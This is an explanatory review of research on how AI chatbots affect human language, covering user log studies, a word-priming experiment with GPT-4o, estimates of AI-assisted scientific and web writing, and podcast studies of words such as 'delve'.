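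The two figures are compatible because the population of users changed. Suppose 100 people write sentences averaging 8 words in April. By September they average 8.6 words, but 300 newcomers have joined who average 13. If everyone writes equally often, the overall average is now 11.9 words, nearly 50 percent higher than in April, although the original users' average has risen by less than 8 percent. Hicke and Tomlinson found this pattern when they grouped occasional users by the date of their first conversation. Those who joined later wrote longer sentences.

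The same study found that people who used Copilot on many days wrote longer sentences than people who used it on few. The frequent users were already writing longer sentences in their early conversations, so they don't seem to have learned to do so through practice.

Sentence length is a crude measure of language, since a user could adopt a dozen words Copilot often uses without writing longer sentences. The average length can also stay the same when some users' sentences get longer over time and others' get shorter.

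In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied the phrasing of the opening messages in about 140,000 conversations by 7,955 WildChat users. They separated what the user wanted from the wording around it. In "Please, write a Python program", for example, the user wants the program, and "please" is part of the wording. They then used a text-embedding model, which gives similar texts similar lists of numbers, to measure how much each user's wording varied.

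Among the 2,032 most sustained users, the number of different requests rose steadily as they had more conversations, but the number of different wordings soon leveled off, with most of the variety appearing within about five conversations. The curves that Zhu and colleagues fitted imply about fourteen kinds of request after twenty conversations but only three or four kinds of wording. When the researchers shuffled the order of each user's conversations, the trend toward greater similarity largely vanished, so that trend reflects a change over time.

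Each user's requests became more consistent in wording, but different users' requests did not become more alike. The average distance between two users' wordings stayed at about 0.156, on a scale where zero means identical, while the distance between one user's successive wordings was between 0.08 and 0.11. If ChatGPT were drawing everyone toward a common way of writing requests, the distance between users should have fallen too. However, a chatbot seldom makes requests, so they are the part of a user's language where it offers the least to copy. Its vocabulary could spread through the rest of a user's writing without affecting these measurements.

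Users sometimes departed from their usual wording, most of all when they wanted emotional support or company. Wording also became more varied among 246 users after they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, roughly as varied as when people first start using a chatbot. However, these users chose when to switch, and may have done so because they had new kinds of work in mind.

Findings from WildChat may not generalize. Hicke and Tomlinson found that its users most resemble Copilot's heaviest users, and that many of its prompts follow identical templates, as if a program had sent them, though most of these prompts date from after the period that Zhu and colleagues studied. WildChat also identifies users only by a scrambled form of their internet address. Several people may share an address, and a person's address can change when they switch networks. Still, two collections with such different users both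 show habits that change slowly, which is reassuring.

### Do the first conversations create the habit?

The wording people use in their first conversations with a chatbot strongly predicts their wording in later ones. Zhu and colleagues compared users who had written a given word or phrase in their first five conversations with users who had not. Those who had written "please" early on used it in 29 percent of the opening messages of later conversations, compared with 2.5 percent for everyone else. For greetings with "hi", the figures were 21 percent and 0.4 percent. All thirteen words and phrases tested were between 5.7 and 49.4 times as common among people who had used them early. For comparison, the letter "b" and the comma were only a little over twice as common.

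This does not show that the first conversations shaped the later ones. Someone who already says "please" to other people out of habit will probably say it to a chatbot in the first conversation and again in the fiftieth. The comparison with "b" doesn't rule out such a habit, because people differ much more in how often they say "please" than in how often they use a common letter.

Zhu and colleagues tried to address the problem with a regression that gives every user a personal baseline for each word. Early use still strongly predicted later use. For "please", the odds of later use were 79 times as high among people who had used it early. But this method can't separate the two explanations, because early use of "please" and general politeness each have only one value per person. The regression compares people who used the word in their first five conversations with people who didn't, and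 those groups would differ even if the first five conversations had no effect. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhu and colleagues say that their data cannot support causal claims.

Separating the explanations would require an experiment that randomly gave new users different starting points. For example, half might see sample requests with "please" and half the same requests without it. If the groups still differed after fifty conversations, the starting point would have caused the difference, because random assignment makes the groups about equally polite to begin with.

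Neither log study can show how people write or speak away from the chatbot, because the logs contain only their conversations with it.

### The mug and the cup

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) address both problems with an experiment in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. The experiment appears in the July 2026 version of the paper, alongside a study of podcasts. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favorable analysis afterward. They recruited 500 people online and excluded four who reported a color vision deficiency, leaving 496.

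Each participant played twelve rounds of a picture game with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o. In each round, the participant saw six pictures, and the chatbot described one of them in writing by naming an object, an activity and an attribute. The participant chose a picture, learned whether the choice was right, and then described the correct picture aloud.

The researchers had secretly told the chatbot which words to use. They had prepared eighteen pairs of synonyms, including "mug" and "cup", "fix" and "repair", and "glossy" and "shiny". Each participant encountered nine of the pairs, and the chatbot used one word from each, chosen at random, in four of the twelve rounds.

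During the game, participants used the chatbot's word 61 percent of the time and the other word of the pair 17 percent of the time. (The figures don't add up to 100 because a description could contain both words or neither.) If the chatbot had had no influence, the two percentages should have been about equal. People's own word preferences cancel out over the whole group, because a person who always says "mug" was as likely to get a chatbot that said "cup" as one that said "mug".

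Participants then spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles, which made them less likely to repeat the last thing they had read.

In the main test, which did not involve the chatbot, participants saw three new sets of pictures and described one picture from each set aloud, as if for another person who would play the game later. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the other word 23 percent of the time. The gap was about 36 percentage points, down from 44 during the game, and it appeared for nouns, verbs and adjectives.

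The researchers next asked, "Have you noticed anything about the language of the chatbot?" Only 15 of the 496 participants (3 percent) mentioned its choice of words, and most of them attributed it to regional or personal style.

Finally, participants saw a picture for each of the nine pairs and chose which of the two words they preferred to use. They picked the chatbot's word 63 percent of the time and the other word 37 percent, a smaller gap than in their own descriptions. Seeing "mug" and "cup" side by side may have reminded some participants which word they normally use.

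The experiment provides good evidence that a short chat can change a person's choice of words after the chat is over. The effect also carried over from text to speech, since participants read the chatbot's words on a screen but used them when speaking.

Yakura and colleagues take the 3 percent figure to suggest that participants adopted the words without intending to. But the question was about the chatbot's language, not the participant's own. Someone who deliberately said "mug" because that word had worked in the game might have found nothing odd about a chatbot using that word for a mug, and so had nothing to report.

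The experiment also had no human partner for comparison. Yakura and colleagues note that the 36-point gap is similar in size to effects from studies of people talking to each other. The gap therefore gives no reason to think that people pick up words more readily from a chatbot than from another person.

### Is it entrenchment?

Yakura and colleagues describe their result as entrenchment, the lasting strengthening of a word in a person's vocabulary through repeated exposure. The results fit that description but do not establish it, largely because the main test came minutes after the game. They acknowledge that a single session can capture only "an early signal" of entrenchment.

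A word that someone has just read and said several times is easier to retrieve for a while, and this effect may not wear off during three minutes of puzzles. People in Brennan and Clark's card experiments also kept saying "the rainbow fish" for a while, but that doesn't show that their vocabulary changed permanently.

The new pictures rule out the simple explanation that participants had only memorized a label for a particular picture. But they are a fairly easy test of whether a word has entered someone's vocabulary, because "mug" applies to a new mug as naturally as to the old one.

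Participants also had reason to treat the chatbot's words as the right ones for the game. The chatbot had just used "mug" in four rounds to help pick out the right picture, and the researchers then asked participants to describe the new pictures for a future player. Even someone who says "cup" at home could sensibly say "mug" again here. A stronger test would check which word the same people used outside the game, in an apparently unrelated task such as describing their kitchen.

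After each of the chatbot's descriptions in the game, participants gave their own aloud, and they usually used the chatbot's word. Some of the later effect may therefore come from practice in saying "mug", in addition to reading it. This matters for everyday use because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe usually has no reason to repeat the answer aloud.

An obvious test for entrenchment would be to bring the participants back after a week or a month. They were randomly assigned a chatbot that said "mug" or one that said "cup", so any remaining difference between the groups would be an effect of the game. A gap of 30 points after a month would be strong evidence of entrenchment, while a gap near zero would mean that the chat had made some words easier to use only for a short time.

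Ordinary use could have a larger or smaller effect than the experiment. A regular user may encounter a chatbot's typical word choices hundreds of times a year, compared with four times in the game. But those encounters are spread out, and in between the user hears and reads a lot of language from other sources, much of which will contain alternatives to those words.

The type of word probably matters too. Switching from "cup" to "mug" is effortless and reveals nothing about the speaker. But people could resist a word like "delve" because listeners associate it with AI and using it might be embarrassing, or a politically loaded name like "death tax" because it conflicts with their beliefs. The 36-point gap therefore may not hold for such words.

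## How far have AI-typical words spread in writing?

AI-typical words have spread furthest in scientific writing. By one estimate, about nine in ten biomedical papers published in December 2025 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The words have also become more common on web pages and, in most of the languages examined, in the news. These counts are good evidence that people publish text models helped write, but much weaker evidence that anyone's own vocabulary has changed.

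### How to tell that a word is AI-typical

A word is AI-typical if language models use it much more often than people did before ChatGPT. One way to find such words is to have a model edit texts from before ChatGPT and see which words it adds. Yakura and colleagues, who ran the "mug" and "cup" experiment, also did this with more than 18,000 scientific abstracts. They told three GPT models to polish, improve or clarify each one, and then compared how many abstracts contained a given word before and after editing. If p is the share of abstracts that contain the word, its odds are p/(1 − p), and the comparison is a log-odds ratio:

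ln(odds after editing) − ln(odds before editing)

Suppose that "showcase" appears in 20 of 10,000 original abstracts and in 400 of the edited ones. Its odds rise from 20/9,980, or about 0.0020, to 400/9,600, or about 0.0417. The logarithms are −6.21 and −3.18, so the log-odds ratio is 3.03, which corresponds to a 21-fold increase in the odds. (The researchers also add one to each count, because zero has no logarithm.)

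Nobody knows exactly which models and instructions people use, so Yakura and colleagues combined the results from different models and instructions in 1,000 randomly weighted mixtures. They call each word's median result its GPT score. "Delve" scored above 4, meaning that editing by the models raised its odds of appearing by a factor of more than 50. "Underscore", "boast" and "meticulous" scored above 2.5, a factor of more than 12.

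Another way to identify AI-typical words is to have a model finish text that a person began. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, cut news sentences from 2020 and 2021 in half, had GPT-4.1-mini complete them, and compared its endings with the real ones. Among 100,000 English endings of each kind, "emphasize" appeared in 16 of the human ones and 5,180 of the model's. Completing a sentence gives the model more freedom than editing one, so some words on the resulting list may reflect what it writes about as well as how it writes. For example, "conservationist", which is in the English top ten, seems to reflect subject matter more than style.

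Both tests depend on the choice of model and instructions, which matters a good deal when researchers use model-written samples to estimate how many published texts were written or edited with a model. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, point out that two teams made such estimates for the same computer science abstracts from early 2024 and got 35 and 18 percent.

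Researchers can instead count words in published texts and look for sudden departures from earlier trends. This method needs no samples from a model, though researchers must still rule out other reasons for the change. The idea comes from studies of excess mortality, which compare deaths during a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years.

### From excess words to a share of papers

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, applied this method to 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. For each word, they drew a line through its frequencies in 2021 and 2022 and extended it to 2024 to get an expected frequency. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. "Potential" was already too common to multiply like that, but the share of abstracts containing it was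 5.2 percentage points higher than expected.

Events also change vocabulary. At the height of the COVID pandemic, in 2021, 190 words exceeded the study's threshold for excess use, and nearly all concerned the subject matter, like "respiratory" and "remdesivir". In 2024, 454 words did, and 379 of those were style words that could appear in a paper on any topic. Two-thirds of the style words were verbs.

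The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, which suggests that models processed at least 5.2 percent of abstracts. Kobak and colleagues got a higher figure by counting abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. Ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave an excess of 13.4 points, and a separate set of 291 rarer words gave 13.6. They concluded that models had processed at least 13.5 percent of abstracts from 2024, or about 200,000 papers a year. The figure was about 5 percent for the United Kingdom and Australia, about 20 percent for China, South Korea and Taiwan, and 41 percent for computational papers from China. Some of this gap may exist because native English speakers use models just as often but delete the words that sound odd.

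The true share is probably much higher than 13.5 percent, because the calculation ignores edited abstracts that would have contained one of the words anyway. Holzwarth and colleagues illustrate this with "these", which appeared in 50 percent of abstracts in December 2025 when the earlier trend predicted 33 percent. Out of every 100 abstracts, then, 67 should have lacked the word, but it appeared in 17 of those. Even if models put "these" into every abstract they touched, they must have touched at least 17/67 of them, or 25 percent. The general formula is:

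share of texts processed ≥ (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Holzwarth and colleagues tried many sets of words and kept the one that gave the highest reliable minimum. Nearly every paper contained at least one word from such a set, so they argue the minimum should be close to the true share. In simulations with known answers, the method was never off by more than two percentage points.

In an analysis of 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers, an estimated 31 percent of abstracts from 2024 contained text written or edited by a language model. By December 2025, the figure was 68 percent for abstracts and 89 percent for full papers. A paper counts toward the 89 percent even if a model polished only one paragraph. Among random 255-word passages, the share was 68 percent in discussion sections and 32 percent in methods sections. These estimates are at least plausible, since more than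 70 percent of researchers in a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley said they used language models for help with writing.

The papers have also become more alike. Before 2023, AI-typical words were much rarer in papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers than in papers from English-speaking countries. By 2025 they were almost as common. An estimated 72 percent of that year's papers from the first group had AI help, compared with 37 percent from English-speaking countries. Groups of texts can converge in this way even if their authors never talk to each other.

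### News in 34 languages

Juzek looked for the same kind of change in the news. For each of 34 languages, he took the 20 content words that GPT-4.1-mini overused most and compared how often they appeared in 2020–2021 and in 2023–2024. As a baseline, he used 20 words that the model and people use about equally often. The news sentences contained 7.1 billion words and punctuation marks in total.

The AI-typical words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. The mean change was +15.1 percent, compared with −4.5 percent for the baseline words. The increase in English was 25.5 percent, far smaller than the 28-fold excess of "delves" in biomedical abstracts, perhaps because journalists usually write in a language they know very well and need an editor less.

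The change also varied widely by language. Use of the words rose by 89 percent in Romanian and 71 percent in German, but fell by 33 percent in Persian and 30 percent in Japanese. Some of this variation may be due to the collection, whose mix of news sites changes from year to year. The sentences come shuffled and without their sources, so Juzek could not check whether, for example, a business site had replaced a sports site. When he used the top 50 words instead of the top 20, the mean increase was 9.9 percent. The pattern is consistent with AI use but doesn't establish the cause.

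The overused words have similar meanings in many languages. Verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" were among the model's 200 most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, nouns meaning "importance" or "priority" in 20, and adjectives meaning "innovative" or "groundbreaking" in 18. Juzek suggests that models learn these preferences mostly in English and carry them over to other languages, because they represent words with related meanings similarly across languages.

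Korean was one of the languages in which the words became rarer, by 22 percent, but a longer series from a different kind of writing suggests that 2024 may have been too early to see a rise. In *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, Lee (2026) applied the excess-word method to about 398,000 Korean abstracts published between 2018 and August 2026. The shift began in late 2024, a year later than in the English abstracts of the same articles. By 2026, a verb meaning "suggest" or "imply" appeared in 21.4 percent of the Korean abstracts, compared with the 5.3 percent predicted from its earlier trend. Plainer verbs became less common, and one meaning "look into" fell to a quarter of its expected frequency.

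### How much of the web?

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) is a study by the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organization. The researchers ran 490,000 English-language pages from a public web archive through a detector, a program trained to tell AI text from human text. The detector found significant signs of AI writing or editing in 10 percent of the pages collected in July 2026. Many of the pages collected that month were older than ChatGPT, and among those published since its release, the share was more than a third.

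The detector flagged about 1 percent of pages on .com sites in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, which gives a rough idea of how often it makes mistakes. The 10 percent figure is therefore unlikely to be mostly false alarms. In 2026, the detector also flagged only about 1 percent of pages on .edu and .gov sites, so any real increase there is hard to distinguish from error.

Bestvater and colleagues also counted some typical features of AI text on pages published since ChatGPT's release. Their vocabulary list has 27 entries, from "delve" and "tapestry" to ordinary words like "key" and "significant". Another feature is "negative parallelism", the pattern "it's not just X, it's Y".

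| Uses per 10,000 words | Early 2023 | Early 2024 | Early 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vocabulary | 11.9 | 25.7 | 24.8 | 26.0 |
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 11.2 |
| Negative parallelism | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

The vocabulary more than doubled in frequency, but nearly all of the increase came in the first year. The early 2023 figure may be unusual, because it comes only from pages that were at most a few months old. After early 2024 the vocabulary's frequency barely changed, even though the share of .com pages that the detector flagged rose from 3.8 to 9.4 percent. Em dashes became common only after early 2025. Both trends would make sense if newer models use fewer of these words and more em dashes.

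### Why do models favor these words?

Language models use "delve" much more than people do, even though they learn from human writing. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, looked for an explanation in the text that models learn from. They identified 21 words that had become more common in biomedical abstracts for no apparent reason and that GPT-3.5 overused. All the words were far rarer in news, Wikipedia and older scientific abstracts than in GPT-3.5's writing. They were also not especially common in any of the varieties of English that Juzek and Ward checked, which counts against some commentators' theory that "delve" comes from Nigerian English because AI companies hire raters in Africa. This evidence is indirect, because developers keep their training data secret.

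Language models seem to pick up their overuse of certain words in the later stages of training. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts to the base and tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model. The base version used "underscore" as a verb 4.3 times per million words, and the tuned version 125 times. "Nuanced" went from 0.6 to 51. The two versions share the same pretraining, so the difference must come from later training, which includes both instruction tuning and preference training. Juzek and Ward think preference training is the likelier source, though this comparison can't separate the two.

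Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer such words. They recruited 400 participants from countries in Africa, Asia and elsewhere where English is widely used, because companies often hire raters there. Participants chose between two abstracts of about the same length that the tuned model had written from the same keywords, one with many of the suspect words and one with few. After removing careless participants, Juzek and Ward had 4,039 choices, of which 52.4 percent went to the abstract with more of the words.

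A 52-to-48 preference is hard to notice in any one rater, but training uses many comparisons and may amplify it. The experiment did not involve training a model, so it doesn't show that such a weak preference is enough to make a word 29 times as common, as happened with "underscore". The abstracts may also have differed in other ways that raters liked.

It is also unclear why people would prefer these words. Raters who skim unfamiliar text may take a word like "underscore" as a sign of quality. Raters also tend to be young, so they may favor words that were already becoming more popular before ChatGPT, as most of these were. Every participant came from the regions where companies recruit raters, so the experiment can't show whether people elsewhere would choose differently. The preference may not last. When the wordier abstract contained "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6 percent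 of the time, perhaps because they associated the word with AI.

### The favorites change

Each new model overuses somewhat different words. When GPT-3.5-turbo edited abstracts from physics, mathematics and computer science, it raised the odds of "delve" about 380-fold, according to Yakura and colleagues. GPT-4-turbo raised them 100-fold and GPT-4o 40-fold. GPT-5 multiplied them by 0.7, meaning it removed the word more often than it added it. GPT-5 also stopped overusing most of the other well-known AI-typical words.

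Models from different companies also differ. Juzek compared how strongly they favored each word, on a scale where 1 means an identical ranking. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.85 with a Claude model but only 0.46 with a Gemini model. In the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, the linguist Karolina Rudnicka says that in texts about diabetes, ChatGPT preferred "glucose" and Gemini preferred "blood sugar".

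A fixed list of AI-typical words therefore goes out of date. "Delve" has become rarer in both writing and speech, which may be because people are avoiding it or because they are using newer models that produce it less. Lee found that the typical words in Korean abstracts changed between 2025 and 2026, as new generations of models appeared. Holzwarth and colleagues used a list based on abstracts from 2024, so their estimate for 2025 is too low if that year's models had already begun to use some of those words less.

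### Pasted in or picked up?

Suppose three scientists each publish an abstract containing the word "underscores". One had a chatbot write the abstract. Another wrote a draft, asked a chatbot to polish it and accepted the changes. The third has never used a chatbot but has read the word in so many recent papers that it now comes to mind. All three abstracts add equally to a count of published words, although only the third scientist's vocabulary has clearly changed.

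Linguists used to be able to assume that a person had chosen the words in a text, but now they often can't. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) call this problem "human-authorship indeterminacy" in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*.

Kobak and colleagues say their method cannot separate direct use of a model from people adopting its words, but they expect adoption to be much smaller and slower. The Korean abstracts offer some support for this. In 2026, a common plain verb for "examine" appeared in 7.3 percent of the abstracts that contained one of the rising words and in 12.7 percent of the others. If authors were picking up new words one at a time, old and new vocabulary should appear together more often. The pattern looks more like whole texts switching style at once, as they would if a model had rewritten them, but Lee notes that an author who had adopted the whole style would produce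 the same pattern.

Adoption would also inflate the estimates of AI use, because they assume that people's own habits have stayed on their earlier trend. In the example of "these", the trend predicted that 33 percent of abstracts would contain the word, and the minimum share of processed abstracts was 25 percent. If people had started using the word more on their own, so that 38 percent of abstracts would now contain it anyway, the minimum would be 12/62, or 19 percent. If people deliberately avoided AI-typical words, the estimates would instead be too low. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and say it is unclear which has the stronger effect.

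Counting words in more published text won't settle the question unless researchers also know how each text was written. They could ask authors, but authors may not admit to using a chatbot. Anderson and colleagues instead studied unscripted conversation, in which speakers have to find their own words.

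## Have AI-typical words entered unscripted speech, and did ChatGPT put them there?

Some AI-typical words have become more common in unscripted speech, most likely because of ChatGPT's release. The increases are far smaller than those in scientific writing, and the best-known one, for "delve", did not last. A little over a year after the release, "delve" was about 44 percent more common than expected in science and technology podcasts, but by early 2026 it was no more common than expected, and perhaps less. The main evidence is the podcast study that Yakura and colleagues published with their "mug" and "cup" experiment.

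### Finding speech that nobody scripted

According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT Is Changing the Words We Use in Conversation*, the idea for the study came about a year after ChatGPT's release, when Yakura noticed using "delve" more and wondered whether other people were too.

The first version, from 2024, analyzed YouTube videos, mostly academic talks. Speakers often prepare such talks in advance, and a "delve" in a script can come from a chatbot as easily as one in a published abstract. When the researchers watched 50 videos that contained the word, they saw possible signs that the speaker was reading in 32 percent of them. They added podcasts in 2025 and made them the main evidence in the July 2026 version.

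That version covers 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours of talk. Each episode had to have at least two speakers who took turns at least four times in its middle ten minutes. But two hosts can read a script together, so in 2026 the researchers added a test of how spontaneous the speech sounds. Three assistants who did not know the purpose of the study listened for "ums", repeated words and corrected mistakes in clips from 399 episodes. A clip with five or more of these in thirty seconds generally counted as spontaneous. The researchers trained a program on these ratings and applied it to the middle of every episode. At the cutoff they chose, the program was about 90 percent accurate.

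A search for "swift" also finds Taylor Swift, a programming language and the SWIFT banking network, so the researchers used a language model to check each occurrence of the words under study and discard those with the wrong meaning. In YouTube's own transcripts, "um" suddenly became more common around May 2020, probably because the company had changed its software, so the researchers transcribed the recordings themselves.

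### How often would people have said "delve" anyway?

"Delve" might have become more common after November 2022 even without ChatGPT, so a rise alone does not show that ChatGPT caused it. Yakura and colleagues estimated how common the word would have been without ChatGPT, using a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT had not affected. Researchers have used this method, called synthetic control, to study California's tobacco control program by comparing California with a mix of other states.

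To build the control for "delve", the researchers started with words that ChatGPT neither favors nor avoids when it edits text. They removed the twenty words closest in meaning to "delve" and, from the rest, took the 100 whose use had followed the most similar path over the six years before ChatGPT's release. They then chose non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that made the weighted average of these words match "delve" as closely as possible over those six years.

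Most of the 100 words got a weight of practically zero. The largest weights went to "arc" (24 percent), "dose" (20 percent), "convey" (16 percent), "trauma" (12 percent) and "Mars" (11 percent). These words only need a history similar to that of "delve" and no particular reason to change when ChatGPT appeared, so it doesn't matter that they have little to do with delving.

The following example has invented numbers and only two control words:

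| Episodes per 1,000 that contain the word | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Arc" | 10 | 20 | 22 |
| "Dose" | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| Synthetic control (half of each) | 20 | 26 | 28 |
| "Delve" | 20 | 26 | 42 |

With equal weights, the two control words reproduce the figures for "delve" exactly in 2020 and 2022. Other weights would do worse. For example, "arc" alone would give 10 and 20. The weights then stay fixed, and the control predicts that 28 episodes in 1,000 would contain "delve" in 2024. The real number is 42, which is 1.5 times the prediction, so the estimated effect of ChatGPT's release is an increase of 50 percent. (The study averages the logarithms of monthly frequencies, but the reasoning is the same.)

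### How much did the words rise?

The real results for "delve" varied a good deal by type of podcast. The table shows how far its use was above or below the synthetic control, with 95 percent confidence intervals in parentheses:

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
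| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |
| All together | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |

The early increase is clear only in science and technology. It is borderline in business, uncertain in education and absent in sports, and for all podcasts together it could easily be due to chance. This pattern would make sense if ChatGPT were the cause, since people who discuss technology for a living probably started using it sooner than people who discuss sports. But it also means the study does not show a change in how people in general talk.

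A single word could also become more common by chance, so the researchers looked at the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, the top 1 percent of the 3,535 words they analyzed in science and technology podcasts. They measured whether each word's use began to grow faster, relative to its own synthetic control, after ChatGPT's release. Growth sped up for 28 of the 36 words, and for 13 of those the change was too large to attribute to month-to-month noise.

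On average, the 36 words' growth relative to their controls sped up by about 7 percent a year (0.030 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). Leaving out "delve", the most famous word, lowers this only to about 6 percent. When the researchers shuffled the GPT scores among all the words, the average for the top 36 rarely exceeded 3 percent.

The words that ChatGPT most strongly avoids did not become rarer, perhaps because people can pick up a word they keep reading but find it hard to notice when one is missing.

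### The fall of "delve"

The 2025 version of the study followed words only until May 2024, 18 months after ChatGPT's release, so it showed only the rise. The 2026 version, with two more years of recordings, shows that use of "delve" later fell. From November 2025 to April 2026, it was below its synthetic control in every category, though the difference was distinguishable from chance only for all podcasts combined, and only barely. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their controls.

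One explanation for the fall is that people began to avoid "delve" because they didn't want to sound like a chatbot. Levin Brinkmann, who worked on the study, has said that many people no longer use the word for this reason. Scientists may have done the same in their writing. Anderson and colleagues found that "delve" fell from about 22 occurrences per million words in biomedical abstracts in 2024 to about 15 in early 2025. They call this a "delve-pushback" and suggest that the word may have acquired a stigma.

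The other explanation is that the models changed. GPT-5, released in August 2025, no longer overuses "delve", so people who read a lot of AI-written text would have seen the word less often.

Avoidance explains more of the pattern than reduced exposure does. If people were saying "delve" less only because they saw it less often, its use should drift back toward the old level but not far below it. GPT-5 also stopped overusing most of the other well-known AI-typical words, yet speakers kept using "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" at elevated rates. These words are less notorious, so speakers have less reason to avoid them. But habits may also outlast the exposure that created them, so use of these words could still fall.

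It's less certain that "delve" fell below its old level. The researchers chose the control's weights using data up to November 2022, so by 2026 the control was predicting more than three years ahead. In sports podcasts, "delve" ended up 38 percent below its control without ever having risen. Sports commentators may have been avoiding it too, or the control words may have become more common for unrelated reasons.

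The reversal also complicates Yakura and colleagues' view that a chatbot's words become entrenched. If "delve" had become a habit for many podcast speakers, they either lost the habit within about two years or learned to suppress it.

### A smaller study that leaves the cause open

Anderson and colleagues at Florida State University looked for the same change in 22.1 million words from about 1,300 episodes of 17 podcasts, most of them about science and technology. Half the episodes were mostly from 2019 to 2021 and half were from 2023 to 2025, with each show supplying the same number to each half. The researchers started with 34 words that earlier work had associated with AI, and 20 of them turned up in the recordings.

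Fourteen of the 20 words became more common and six less common. The average increase, weighted toward words that occurred more often, was about 23 percent. As a baseline, the researchers counted 87 synonyms, such as "explore" and "investigate" for "delve". About half of these became more common and half less common, for an average increase of 3 percent.

The results for single words are much less reliable. Florida State University's announcement of the study, *On-screen and now IRL*, lists "meticulous" among the words with considerable increases. Its frequency more than doubled, but only from about five occurrences to about a dozen in the whole collection, which could easily be chance. "Delve" rose by 47 percent, close to the 44 percent Yakura and colleagues found, but the increase was not statistically significant either. "Surpass" and "boast" rose significantly, by about 140 percent each.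 "Crucial" and "realm" fell significantly, although people often cite both as typical of AI.

"Align" also rose significantly, by 37 percent, but Anderson and colleagues suspect that this reflects the growing discussion of how to align AI with human values. Some of the overall increase may also come from hearing more of the guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, which often features AI researchers. Because its episodes had become longer, the show's share of the words rose from about 21 percent in the earlier period to 31 percent in the later one.

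Anderson and colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT caused the increase. Many of the words were already becoming more common in scientific writing before 2022, and they might have caught on in speech anyway, as "touch base" and "awesome" did in the 2000s. In that case, language models may have sped up the change without starting it. Juzek, one of the three researchers, told the Reuters Institute that he considers this more likely than AI changing English on its own.

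Both studies found increases of tens of percent in speech, far below the 28-fold excess of "delves" in biomedical abstracts. Anderson and colleagues take this gap as a sign that much of the increase in writing comes from people using models as tools. If scientists had adopted "delve" into their own vocabulary on anything like that scale, it should be far more noticeable when people talk about science.

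### The same people, writing and speaking

Comparing podcasts with biomedical abstracts is rough because mostly different people produce them. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares writing and speech within one group, using more than 30,000 abstracts and 1,000 talks from three machine learning conferences. It tracks eight words that ChatGPT favors, including "significant", "crucial" and "additionally".

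At one of the conferences, the eight words became more common after 2022 both in the abstracts of papers presented as talks and in the talks themselves. The rise was smaller in the talks, but it still stood out from the changes in other groups of words about as common. Yakura and colleagues repeated their analysis on 360,445 academic talks from the YouTube channels of research institutions. "Delve" rose above its synthetic control there too, as did "comprehend", "boast", "swift" and "meticulous".

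These results show that people are hearing the words, but they are weaker evidence about speakers' own vocabulary than the podcast results. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may have used a model to prepare their talks or slides. A speaker who reads "significant" off a slide has not necessarily adopted the word.

### Were the words already on the rise?

Anderson and colleagues say they can't attribute the increase to AI because they can't know what would have happened without it. A synthetic control is meant to estimate that. The control words must follow the same path as "delve" before ChatGPT's release, so the method accounts for earlier trends. If the use of "delve" had been growing by 5 percent a year, its control would have grown by about 5 percent a year too.

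But a control chosen to fit the past will usually fit the future less well. In the science and technology podcasts, the typical word had almost no trend relative to its control before ChatGPT's release. Afterward, it drifted up or down relative to its control by about 3.5 percent a year, whether or not ChatGPT favored it. A small rise in the use of a single word is therefore very weak evidence of ChatGPT's influence.

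The researchers addressed this with placebo tests, which repeat the analysis where there should be no effect. They treated each of the 100 control words for "delve" as if it were AI-typical and built a synthetic control for it. For each word, they then divided the average squared gap between the word and its synthetic control after ChatGPT's release by the average squared gap before it. The ratio for "delve" was 4.18, higher than for any of the 100 other words. If "delve" were an ordinary word, its chance of ranking first would be 1 in 101.

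They also repeated the analysis with 28 fake release dates, all at least 18 months before ChatGPT's real release, and measured how use of the 36 most ChatGPT-preferred words changed after each one. Use of the words never accelerated as much as it did after the real release. This is good evidence against the idea that the words were simply catching on by themselves. If they were, each would have taken off in its own time, and there would be no reason for so many to do so around the end of 2022.

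The 28 dates are not independent tests, since they are spaced only a month apart and the periods that follow them overlap. The fake dates also can't rule out another cause that began at about the same time as ChatGPT.

### Did people just talk more about AI?

One such cause is the boom in conversation about AI, which ChatGPT's release helped set off. A podcast host interviewing the founder of an AI company may call a product "innovative" or ask the founder to "showcase" it without having picked up either word from a chatbot.

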